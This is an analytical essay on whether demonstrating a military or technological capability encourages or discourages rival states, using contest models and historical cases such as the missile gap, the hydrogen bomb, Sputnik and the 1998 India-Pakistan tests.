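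Halac and colleagues also ask whether a successful contestant would want to tell its rivals. The news would make them more confident that they could succeed too, but would reduce the prize each could expect to receive. When the shared prize is large enough, the first effect is stronger and the news makes rivals work harder, so the successful contestant keeps quiet. When the share is too small, the news could make them stop. In many contests, a contestant cannot prove its success without handing over the innovation. A Netflix entrant, for example, probably could not have done so without sharing its algorithm. States often can prove success without giving away the innovation, since a test explosion shows that a bomb works without disclosing its design.

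### From prize contests to states

Neither model includes states or accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues model both, but they take as given which states are racing and how much each spends, so their model cannot show whether a demonstration draws in new states. They suggest that later work could let states decide whether to enter.

Several assumptions of the contest model fail for states, and they do not all fail in the same direction.

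The most important one concerns losing. A contestant who drops out of the Netflix Prize loses nothing when someone else wins. A state whose rival acquires a decisive weapon may be much worse off than before. Take the case in which the prize is 2.8 and a demonstration makes the laggard quit. If the laggard also suffers a loss $L$ when the leader wins, it will race on once

$$R + \frac{\mu}{\mu + r}\,L\ \ge\ 3.1,$$

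which here means a loss of at least 0.36, or about an eighth of the prize. Even moderate enmity can thus turn a discouraging demonstration into one that keeps the rival racing. This is a strong reason to expect discouragement to be weaker between hostile states than between firms or programmers.

Real tests and publications may also reveal methods that help a rival's engineers choose an approach or avoid a dead end. The model leaves this out, since an announcement in it changes what the laggard believes but does not make its work easier. If a demonstration doubled the laggard's $\lambda$ from 2 to 4, the prize it needed to stay in the race would fall from 3.1 to 2.55, so a prize of 2.8 would be enough. A leader deciding whether to demonstrate its success should therefore consider how much the demonstration would reveal about its methods, as well as what it would prove possible.

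The model also caps each competitor's effort, so a demonstration cannot speed up a rival that is already working at the maximum. Governments, however, can multiply a project's budget or give it higher priority. Among states, encouragement may therefore lead a rival already in the race to work faster, which the model rules out.

Other simplifications make the model understate how discouraged a laggard would be. In the model, the leader's chance of finishing the weapon is the same every month, however long it has been working, and the laggard needs only one success to catch up. Real leaders accumulate experience, factories and trained staff, which make them more likely to finish. If the leader's monthly chance of finishing were three times the laggard's by the time the laggard had its own proof of concept, the laggard would quit even with a prize of 4.

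Economists disagree about how a lead affects effort when racers can see it. *To Fight or to Give Up?* models a race with a fixed deadline, in which both players work hard while they are level and effort collapses quickly once one takes a lead. Bimpikis and colleagues cite a different result by Hörner (2004), in which firms invest most when they are far ahead, to make the lead last, or when they are so far behind that the rival may soon be out of reach. So a large visible lead may make one laggard give up and another make a last effort.

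Unlike the contestants in the model, states also differ in skill. Bimpikis and colleagues note that when skills vary, a competitor's success partly reflects that competitor's own skill. A small state that sees a superpower succeed may conclude only that superpowers can do it. In the example with a prize of 4, such a state would join the race only if it were at least 55% sure that it could repeat the achievement. A demonstration that raised its confidence from 30% to 50% would not be enough to bring it in.

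Trust poses a similar problem. A contest sponsor can check a claim before announcing it, while a state that announces its own success has reasons to exaggerate. If the rival doubts the claim, it is less sure that the goal is reachable and that the rival itself is behind, so both effects shrink. The model cannot predict the effect of a partly believed demonstration without an estimate of each doubt.

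Finally, a state may not know how much the prize is worth. In *Fighting for Lemons*, competitors have private information about a prize that is worth the same to all of them. Losing a round suggests that the rival values the prize highly, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind. A demonstration after years of heavy spending could have the same effect on a government that had dismissed the weapon as a curiosity. It would show that the rival thought the weapon worth the money, so the government might raise its own estimate of $R$ even if it had never doubted that the weapon was possible.

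A demonstration is most likely to draw a rival into the race when the two states are hostile and similar in ability, particularly if the demonstration is early and convincing and reveals something about the method. A weaker state that faces a large and lasting lead has more reason to give up, unless it expects to gain from coming second.

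## The case for showing a capability

A large lead can discourage a trailing rival only if the rival knows about it. Likewise, a weapon can deter an attack only if the attacker expects to face it. Advocates of showing capabilities therefore argue that secrecy wastes much of their value, and that rivals who don't know the truth may imagine something worse.

### Deterring an attack

George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said "There's no deterrence in a black program", using the Pentagon's term for a secret project. Mahnken (2020) quotes him in *Selective Disclosure* and warns that a rival that doesn't account for secret weapons may start a war in the false belief that it can win. One of his examples is Perimetr, a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret for some time after building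 it, so American planners who thought that killing the leadership might prevent retaliation would have had no reason to change their minds.

A rival may know that a weapon exists but doubt that it works. In *Signals of strength*, Montgomery (2019) argues that military strength is hard to judge, so a state may need a demonstration to convince others that its weapons work. He observes that researchers usually assume states disguise their capabilities, or show them only for prestige or to prove that they are willing to fight.

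Suppose that country B is considering an invasion, and values success at 100 and its losses from the war at 45. It will then invade if it thinks its chance of winning is above 45%. It currently puts the chance at 60%, but country A has a secret missile that would cut this to 30%. If A says nothing, B invades and probably loses, and A has to fight a war that it could have prevented. If A shows that the missile works, B does not invade. But B can now start work on a countermeasure, and if it finds one that raises its chance to 50%, it will invade.

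Advocates of concealment would reply that A's demonstration has secured peace only until B can counter the missile. Showing it may still be worthwhile if B needs twenty years, or if A will have something better by then. Much as *Conceal or Reveal?* does, Mahnken advises leaders to ask how quickly and cheaply a rival could respond. He adds that they should ask how soon their own state could take the next step. A state with several successors in development can show its current weapon at less risk, whereas a state with few options may do better to hide what it has.

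American stealth aircraft show how a government can reveal a capability in stages. The press reported in 1975 that the Pentagon was funding research on aircraft that could evade radar. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, confirmed that the technology existed and said that it altered the military balance. The first stealth fighters entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil them until November 1988. Disclosure looked fairly safe by then, because American intelligence had judged in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least a decade.

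Politics also influenced this timing. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to answer critics of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the news shocked the managers of the stealth programme. Mahnken also reports that after the fighter entered service, the Soviet Union raised spending on air defence by 8% a year. This increase counts in favour of display if the aim was to divert Soviet money from offensive weapons, but against it if the aim was to keep stealth working.

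China has moved from hiding new weapons to parading them. Mahnken writes that it long concealed them to avoid a concerted foreign response, but in 2015 it displayed the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile. He thinks China revealed this missile gradually enough to sow doubt without spurring the West to act. The Diplomat (2025) called another parade in 2025 "deterrence theatre" and judged most of the equipment evolutionary. It is hard to know whether such parades deter anyone, because when no war happens there is little evidence of why.

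Researchers disagree about whether a state should save its disclosures for a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses formal models and historical cases to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability: instead of taking military action, to restrain a rival that is taking dangerous risks, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken expects less from a disclosure in a crisis, because a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political motives driving the conflict. He thinks peacetime disclosures are more likely to work.

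### Persuading a rival to stay out of the race

A leader may also show its lead to make others abandon a race or never enter it. A simple calculation shows when this should work. Let $q$ be the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader, $C$ the cost of the work it still has to do, $R$ the prize, and $L$ its loss if the leader wins. On average, racing is worth $qR - (1-q)L - C$ to the laggard, while dropping out is worth $-L$. It should race if

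$$q(R+L) > C.$$

Suppose the remaining work costs 5. A laggard with a 25% chance of overtaking the leader should race if $R+L$ is more than 20. If a demonstration reveals a gap so large that the chance is only 5%, the laggard should race only if $R+L$ is more than 100. With a modest prize, $R+L$ is below 100, so the laggard gives up.

If both states expect a weapon to settle their rivalry, losing the race might hurt the laggard about as much as winning would help it. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that believes this about a technology has reason to pursue it even with a small chance of winning. Showing a capability therefore discourages rivals least in the races where the leader most wants them to drop out.

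A demonstration should discourage a rival most before it has spent much, while $C$ is still large, but the encouragement effect also tends to be strongest then. The leader must also be right about the size of its lead, because if the rival's secret programme is further along than the leader supposed, the demonstration may show the rival that it could win with a little more effort.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forgo nuclear weapons and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, as an example of discouragement. Everyone knows how far ahead the nuclear powers are, and states that could probably build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to race. North Korea, which is much more hostile toward its rivals, built one.

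The restraint of states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that showing a capability discourages others from pursuing it. The treaty offers members civilian nuclear technology, and states that break it risk retaliation, so either could explain their restraint. Argentina and Brazil knew about the American and Soviet arsenals throughout the years they enriched uranium outside international inspection, and they joined only in the 1990s. Neither needed to catch up with a superpower, since a few weapons would have been enough to threaten a neighbour.

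### The missile gap

A state that cannot see a rival's forces still has to plan for them, and it may guard against the worst case. Albert Einstein said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The best-known such overestimate is the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared between 1957 and 1961 but that did not exist.

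In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it used a version of the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this as an attempt to discourage the United States, which might stop competing and accept Soviet demands if it believed it was far behind.

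The United States had few ways to check the claim. Its U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, but not enough to rule out hidden missile bases, and the flights ended after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. In a now declassified estimate from December 1957, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten operational ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 two or three years after the first ones. The US Air Force privately expected hundreds as early as 1959, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

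In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. In June 1961 its intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, with more satellite photographs and other new information, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual Soviet total at four missiles, compared with 40 on the American side.

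Kennedy, by then president, let Khrushchev know that the bluff had failed. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Gilpatric did not have to publish satellite photographs to convince Khrushchev, because Khrushchev already knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

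Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the Soviet strategy backfired, because the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. By their figures, the United States had only 40 ICBMs when it learned that it was ahead, and over 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a Soviet lead may have started programmes that were later hard to stop, but it cannot by itself explain why the United States added more than 900 missiles after learning that it had the lead.

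They also suggest that the United States might not have taken such risks if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. This is doubtful, because the Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and was not discouraged. Once both countries had tested ICBMs, they were largely building more of a known weapon. The United States had good reason to want missiles that could retaliate after an attack, whichever country had built them first. Proof of a large Soviet force might have alarmed it even more than the boasts did.

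The Soviet Union could not prove its boasts because they were false. It could have calmed the United States by showing that it had only four missiles, but this would have exposed its weakness. Advocates of concealment can also argue that the boasting did more harm than the secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile gap with South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons, made no claims about them and set off no race. The comparison is imperfect because neither superpower had to fear a South African attack, but it suggests that secrecy is most provocative when a country keeps hinting at what it is hiding.

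The American disclosure ended the Soviet bluff about its missiles, but it also made the Soviet Union's weakness public and did not calm the rivalry. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians believe that one motive was to make up for its shortage of ICBMs.

### Why proof is costly

A state with hundreds of missiles might boast about them, but so might a state with four. If both are equally likely to boast, a rival learns nothing from the boast and must rely on its own guess.

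A test flight is good evidence that a missile works, because a state without a working missile would struggle to fake one, but it does not show how many missiles the state has. Even a display of real weapons can mislead observers about numbers. Mahnken recounts that at the 1955 Aviation Day show, the Soviet air force flew its small fleet of M-4 Bison bombers in a way that made it look much larger.

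To prove how many missiles it has, a state must let its rival count them, which may also show the rival where to aim. The first Soviet ICBMs stood on a few large, exposed launch pads, so a convincing tour would have shown the United States what to target. A state would lose some capabilities entirely by proving them. For example, it could quote a rival's coded message to show that it can read them, but the rival would then change its codes.

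A state that would give away too much by fully proving a capability might reveal only part of the evidence. Mahnken suggests that a government with a record of hiding capabilities and later revealing them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve, which could make rivals cautious about weapons they have never seen. But that reputation also encourages rivals to assume the worst, so they may hesitate to attack but still spend heavily to protect themselves.

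### Displays meant to deceive

A government may also want its rival to overreact. Mahnken uses the term "dead ends" for displays that draw a rival into unproductive work. His examples are two very expensive weapons, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, which the Soviet Union developed to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft. The United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers it used instead. However, the American projects were genuine, including the XB-70 bomber, which the United States later cancelled. The episode shows that a visible project can misdirect a rival, but not that a government can do this on purpose.

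The United States planned a deception for the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four missile-defence tests between February 1983 and June 1984. The Army wanted to show that an interceptor could destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it. The first three attempts failed and the fourth succeeded.

In 1993 former Reagan officials told the New York Times that the Star Wars programme had deceived both Moscow and Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, scientists on the project said they had rigged the fourth test, partly to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. The Independent reported an allegation that the interceptor and its target had carried radio beacons to guide them together.

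The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated these claims. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to deceive the Soviet Union into overrating American defences by making near misses look like hits. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Mahnken explains that the Army had intended to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, but the interceptor missed by too much.

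GAO found that the fourth test's success was real. The interceptor steered by its own infrared sensor, not by a beacon, and the collision destroyed the target without explosives. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, which GAO considered reasonable because of doubts about the sensor's performance. But the Defense Department had not told Congress about this change or the deception plan.

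The Army never carried out the planned trick, so it cannot have fooled the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders did take American missile defence seriously. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, recalled their conviction that American technology "had scored again", but he was describing their reaction to a statement by Reagan, not to a staged hit. The genuine hit in 1984 and the Army's silence about the changes to the target may both have added to their concern.

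Mahnken gives several reasons why the Defense Department abandoned the deception. After two misses, the department would have struggled to present the system as reliable. If the Soviet Union had discovered the trick, it might have begun to doubt American technological superiority in general. The plan was also hard to manage and took up staff time. The United States could exhaust the Soviet Union by provoking it to spend, because the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, but Mahnken doubts that it could now do the same to China. A display meant to do so would have to cost China far more than it cost the United States.

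In a technology race, a successful fake could also create the competitor it was meant to weaken, because a rival that believes a faked proof of concept is as encouraged by it as by a real one. The rival wastes its money, as the deceiver intended, if the goal is impossible, but it may get there first if the goal is possible.

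## What demonstrations did to rivals in the nuclear and space races

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" for the moment when other states have seen what a military innovation can do. In his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Hiroshima is the demonstration point for nuclear weapons. After a demonstration point, other states decide whether to adopt the innovation, counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay out. Horowitz, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2010), says their responses depend on how much money and organisational change the innovation would require.

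This framework suits a state that had not been working on the weapon, such as Sweden. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, Sweden's supreme commander asked the defence research institute to find out what was known about the new bomb, and Sweden kept open the option of building one until the 1960s. But the main rivals in the nuclear and space races already had their own programmes, so one has to judge a demonstration's effect against what they were already doing.

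### The atomic bomb

The idea of an atomic bomb was public from the start, but governments could still hide whether anyone had found a practical way to build one. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, points out that people openly discussed chain reactions within months of the discovery of fission, and that by the early 1940s atomic bombs were a common subject in science journalism and science fiction.

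American physicists gradually began to withhold papers on fission in 1940, though Emery-Xu and colleagues note that major results appeared in open journals as late as 1942. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the air force, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942 he searched foreign journals for responses to his work. He found almost nothing on fission, even from physicists who had led the field, and concluded that they were now working in secret. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. In the contest models, a rival's silence is discouraging when a success would have been visible. Flerov was encouraged by the silence because the physicists had been publishing and then stopped.

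Soviet intelligence already knew what Flerov had guessed, because agents in London had told Moscow in the autumn of 1941 that a secret British committee thought a uranium bomb feasible. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory the next year. It is hard to tell how much Flerov's letter contributed, since the spies' reports also gave reason to resume the work.

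The Soviet project stayed small for the rest of the war. Kurchatov's laboratory had about a hundred staff at the end of 1944. That year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Soviet Union also had a source inside it, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. According to Hirsch and Mathews's *The H-Bomb* (1990), he came to understand the designs of both American fission bombs completely.

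In May 1945 Kurchatov and a senior official asked Stalin to speed up the Soviet atomic project, with little result. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put it under a Special Committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. By 1950, American intelligence estimated that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people.

Hiroshima confirmed to the Soviet leadership that their spies' reports were accurate, though it added little to what they knew about whether an American project existed or how the bomb worked. Beria had reason to want this confirmation, since a rival could have planted the reports. It may have greatly affected spending even if Soviet scientists had few doubts. A government might fund a laboratory on a 30% chance of success, but want to be at least 80% sure before it builds reactors and uranium plants in a country ruined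 by war. Hiroshima also showed the weapon's value, since one bomb had destroyed a city and the United States had been willing to use it.

Other events could explain part of the increase. Japan's surrender freed Soviet money and labour at almost the same time. On 12 August the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, which described the main ways of producing bomb material but left out how the plutonium bomb worked. Much of it confirmed what Kurchatov had read in stolen documents, but he could show those documents to very few people. Any Soviet engineer could read the Smyth Report, which appeared in Russian in 1946.

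Britain was holding a group of German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations when they heard about Hiroshima. Their reaction is a better test of what the news alone could do. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German uranium project, at first refused to believe it, and that evening he thought a bomb might need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later, with little more than news reports to work from, he gave the others a lecture on how the bomb worked, using a far smaller estimate of the uranium needed. This supports Wiener's view that knowing a problem has an answer is a large part of solving it. But Heisenberg had solved only a physics problem, and most of the cost of a bomb was in the factories.

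The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, call it a "Sovietized" copy of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Hirsch and Mathews report that spying probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. It is harder to say how much time the bombing of Hiroshima saved, because Japan's surrender, the Smyth Report and Stalin's decree all followed within two weeks.

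### The advice to postpone the hydrogen bomb test

The Soviet Union did not announce its 1949 test. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and President Truman made the news public on 23 September. American officials then argued about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion and releases far more energy than fission alone.

The Soviet fission bomb made American officials worry about coming second in the race for a fusion bomb, though it was no evidence that one was possible. An Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States (1949), says that "vigorous action now" was necessary for reasonable assurance of having the weapon as soon as the Soviet Union might. But it also says that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy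 in retaliation by 1956. On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to continue. Six weeks later, after news of Fuchs's spying broke, he ordered an all-out effort, although nobody yet knew how to make one.

The Soviet Union had already started work on a hydrogen bomb. Physics Today (1996) describes an October 1945 report in the London Times in which the physicist Marcus Oliphant said it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used against Japan. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, intelligence that arrived in 1945 led to a small Soviet research project under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich. In the spring of 1948, Klaus Fuchs handed over a more detailed report. Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and set up a second team, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov.

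The Soviets had overestimated the American project. The main design that Fuchs described, Edward Teller's "classical Super", did not work. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in 1952 that anyone who followed it would have failed as the Americans did. Zeldovich's team spent years on a Soviet version, but Sakharov's team invented a different design within months, the Sloika or "layer cake", which surrounded a fission core with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The leak therefore wasted some Soviet effort, but it also led the Soviets to form the team that built their first thermonuclear weapon.

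In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel until it is dense enough to burn. The United States scheduled the first full test, code-named Mike, for 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election.

The State Department's Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised postponing the first hydrogen bomb test. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists the other consultants at the panel's May 1952 meeting as Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Bush, who had run American military research during World War II, personally took the advice to the secretary of state.

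Bush and Oppenheimer expected Soviet scientists to learn a lot from the test's debris. At a hearing in 1954, Bush said he was sure of it, because American scientists had learned from the debris of the 1949 Soviet test what type of bomb it was and how it was built. He had hoped to offer the Soviet Union an agreement to ban such tests, which would need no inspectors because each side could detect a violation at once. He thought an American test would end any chance of that agreement. He also objected to leaving a new president responsible for a test that his predecessor had just carried out.

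State Department officials were less worried about timing. They wrote in a memorandum printed in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952) that they saw no necessary connection between the elections and the panel's work. Other officials were more afraid of delay, and one wrote in a letter, also in Foreign Relations of the United States, that it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union were the first to have about a hundred deliverable thermonuclear weapons.

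The United States tested Mike on schedule. The explosion was equivalent to more than 10 million tons of TNT, but the device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. Officials expected to need about another 18 months to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this test as an attempt at deterrence, but American officials could not agree on whether to tell anyone about it. The National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952) records that the secretary of defense opposed the Atomic Energy Commission's draft announcement. The Commission's eventual statement mentioned only experiments that contributed to thermonuclear research. If the government had tested mainly to deter, it would probably have decided beforehand what to announce.

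### Whether the test helped the Soviet programme

Hirsch and Mathews argue that Mike's fallout may have revealed the secret of the design. Compressed fusion fuel produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons, and heavy atoms nearby absorb many of them in quick succession, forming unusual isotopes and elements. A good laboratory could infer from the proportions of these products that the fuel had been compressed far more than chemical explosives would allow.

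Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that this was "the key to the whole business". The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955, and he thought three years was about the time it would have needed to study the debris and then design and build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later without the debris. Neither could show that Soviet scientists had used the debris, and Hirsch and Mathews say they do not know.

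Scientists could learn a great deal from fallout. In September 1953, a panel that included Bethe studied debris from the August test of the Sloika. Wellerstein and Geist report that the panel identified highly enriched uranium, estimated how much of it the bomb contained, and found signs of a substantial fusion reaction. Bethe also recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had discovered the importance of compression from Soviet debris that the United States had given them.

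The history of the Soviet programme makes it less likely that Mike's fallout was decisive. Sakharov had proposed using a separate atomic bomb to compress a Sloika in January 1949, almost four years before Mike. He did not know how to compress it evenly on all sides, and evidence that the Americans had achieved compression would not have shown him how. A Soviet document of January 1954 shows that he and Zeldovich returned to the idea only after their other designs had reached their limits. They solved the problem that spring by using the radiation from the atomic bomb, as Teller had proposed. Sakharov called this the "Third Idea".

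The timing also makes it less likely that Soviet scientists learned the principle from Mike's fallout. The Soviet Union needed about 18 months to get from the principle to a successful test, much as the United States had. If its scientists had learned the principle from the fallout early in 1953, they should have been able to test a bomb in 1954. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow in the hope of finding traces of the American test, but that a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. American scientists did not publish their discovery of two new elements in Mike's debris until 1955, when the Soviet design already existed.

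The speed of Soviet progress has several other explanations. Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on an early form of compression by radiation. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) reports that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said he collected documents about it from Fuchs in London in March 1948. Zeldovich apparently read this material without seeing its importance. *The Riddle of the Third Idea* suggests that Sakharov found the solution independently in 1954 and that Zeldovich then recognised it from Fuchs's report.

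German Goncharov, who worked in Sakharov's group, thought that a different American test had reminded Soviet scientists of Fuchs's report. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a bomb about 40 times as powerful as the Sloika, and Soviet scientists might have inferred from this that a much better design existed. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspected another spy. No document supports either theory. Wellerstein and Geist stress the Soviet scientists' own experience, since the scientists' first sketch of the new weapon simply put an atomic bomb and a Sloika at opposite ends of a heavy box. Their explanation seems to need the fewest assumptions, though it does not rule out a hint from Fuchs's report.

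Mike more clearly affected how urgently Soviet leaders treated the work. In December 1952 Beria told the project's leaders that the United States had apparently carried out experiments of this kind, and ordered every effort to finish the Sloika. The team had been working on that design since 1948, so Mike did not start the project, though it may have hurried its test in August 1953. The New York Review of Books found no evidence that Soviet leaders ever hesitated to pursue thermonuclear weapons.

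Information may also have leaked from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who had analysed Soviet nuclear work for the American government, told De Geer that shortly before the American breakthrough he had given Ulam intelligence about Soviet experiments in compressing fusion materials, and that he believed this had inspired Ulam. This is one man's recollection from decades later, but it suggests that the leader in a race can also learn from the state behind it.

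Rivals learned less from fallout once states tested underground. Teller later regretted not using this as an argument against the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests, since American scientists had learned so much from Soviet debris. Other countries can still detect the shock from an underground explosion, which can show them that a bomb works, but they learn much less about its design.

### Sputnik

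Americans knew before Sputnik that a satellite was possible and that the Soviet Union was trying to launch one. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced similar plans within days.

President Eisenhower did not treat the satellite program as a race. He gave priority to long-range missiles, and he wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries before the United States launched any to take photographs. His administration therefore chose Vanguard, a new rocket with few military connections, over an Army proposal that used an existing missile. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the United States underestimated Soviet progress.

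Because the United States publicized its satellite plans, Soviet engineers knew what date they had to beat. When their large scientific satellite fell behind schedule, the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, proposed launching a much simpler one first to get ahead of the Americans. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. It weighed 84 kilograms, far more than the American Vanguard rocket could lift. A second Soviet satellite, launched a month later, weighed half a ton and carried a dog. Americans learned from the launches that they were behind and that Soviet rockets were powerful, which added to fears of a missile gap.

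Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Sputnik prompted Eisenhower to give Vanguard a higher priority. But Vanguard's rocket exploded on its first attempt to launch a satellite in December 1957, and the Army put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. The Army had received permission less than three months earlier and used a rocket much like the one the administration had passed over in 1955. The United States had been close to launching a satellite for some time, so Sputnik mainly increased its government's motivation to do so.

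In 1958 the United States set up NASA and a new military research agency, and Congress approved about a billion dollars for education in science and other subjects. NASA's spending rose from about $400 million in 1960 to nearly $6 billion in 1966. Most of this growth came after May 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man into orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that NASA received over 4% of the federal budget in each year from 1964 to 1966.

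Sputnik accounts for only part of the American space programme. Eisenhower tried to calm the public, while his opponents in Congress had good reason to exploit the alarm. The encouragement effect explains very little here, since nobody needed convincing that satellites were possible. Americans learned from Sputnik that they were behind in a race they could still win, and that losing it would be embarrassing.

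### India and Pakistan in 1998

Pakistan decided to seek a nuclear weapon before India had tested one. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered scientists to pursue one in January 1972, weeks after a war with India in which Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. India held its first nuclear test, which it called peaceful, in May 1974. The test made the Pakistani project more urgent and helped it recruit A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist in the Netherlands who wrote to Bhutto a few months later. Khan brought back stolen designs for enriching uranium, which Pakistan could not have learned from India's test.

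By 1998 India and Pakistan each had good reason to think the other could build nuclear weapons. The United States had cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990, when the president could no longer certify that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. India had prepared to test again in 1995, but held back after American satellites spotted the preparations and Washington objected. A new Indian government took office in March 1998 after promising in its campaign to make India a nuclear power. It hid its test preparations so well that American intelligence gave no warning, and it tested on 11 and 13 May.

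Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May. It could respond within 17 days of the first Indian test only because it had finished development years earlier. The Indian tests affected whether Pakistan would show weapons it had already decided to build. The United States offered Pakistan aid if it held back and threatened sanctions if it tested. But the Pakistani government faced strong public pressure to respond, and it feared that India would doubt a deterrent Pakistan had never tested.

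India's decision to test also had causes other than a Pakistani demonstration. Pakistan flew a new medium-range missile in April 1998, but India's governing party had already made its promise, and India had been ready to test in 1995.

### Four races in one table

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model of technology races with four historical cases. They classify each case by the gap between the laggard and a capable leader, and by whether information about capabilities was private or public. They also judge how much risk the laggard took in each case.

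| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the ICBM race |
| Public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The pattern matches Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument that public information is dangerous when racers are close and reassuring when they are far apart. But there is only one case of each kind, and they chose the cases as illustrations. They also don't measure the gap between racers, so the match depends heavily on how one classifies each case.

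South Africa is hard to place in Emery-Xu and colleagues' table. They class its gap as small, but they also name the United States and the Soviet Union as its adversaries, and both had thousands of far more powerful weapons. Moving South Africa to the "large gap" column would put it in the same cell as the ICBM race, which had the opposite result. The ICBM race is also hard to place, because the United States was thought to be behind but was really ahead, so the true size of the gap cannot explain what it did.

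Risk also means different things in different cases. In the ICBM race it means a rapid build-up of missiles, and in the space race it means a hurried satellite programme. The treaty is not a race. None of the entries measures how much safety a state gave up. For the space race, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but that happened in 1986, long after the race to launch a satellite or reach the Moon.

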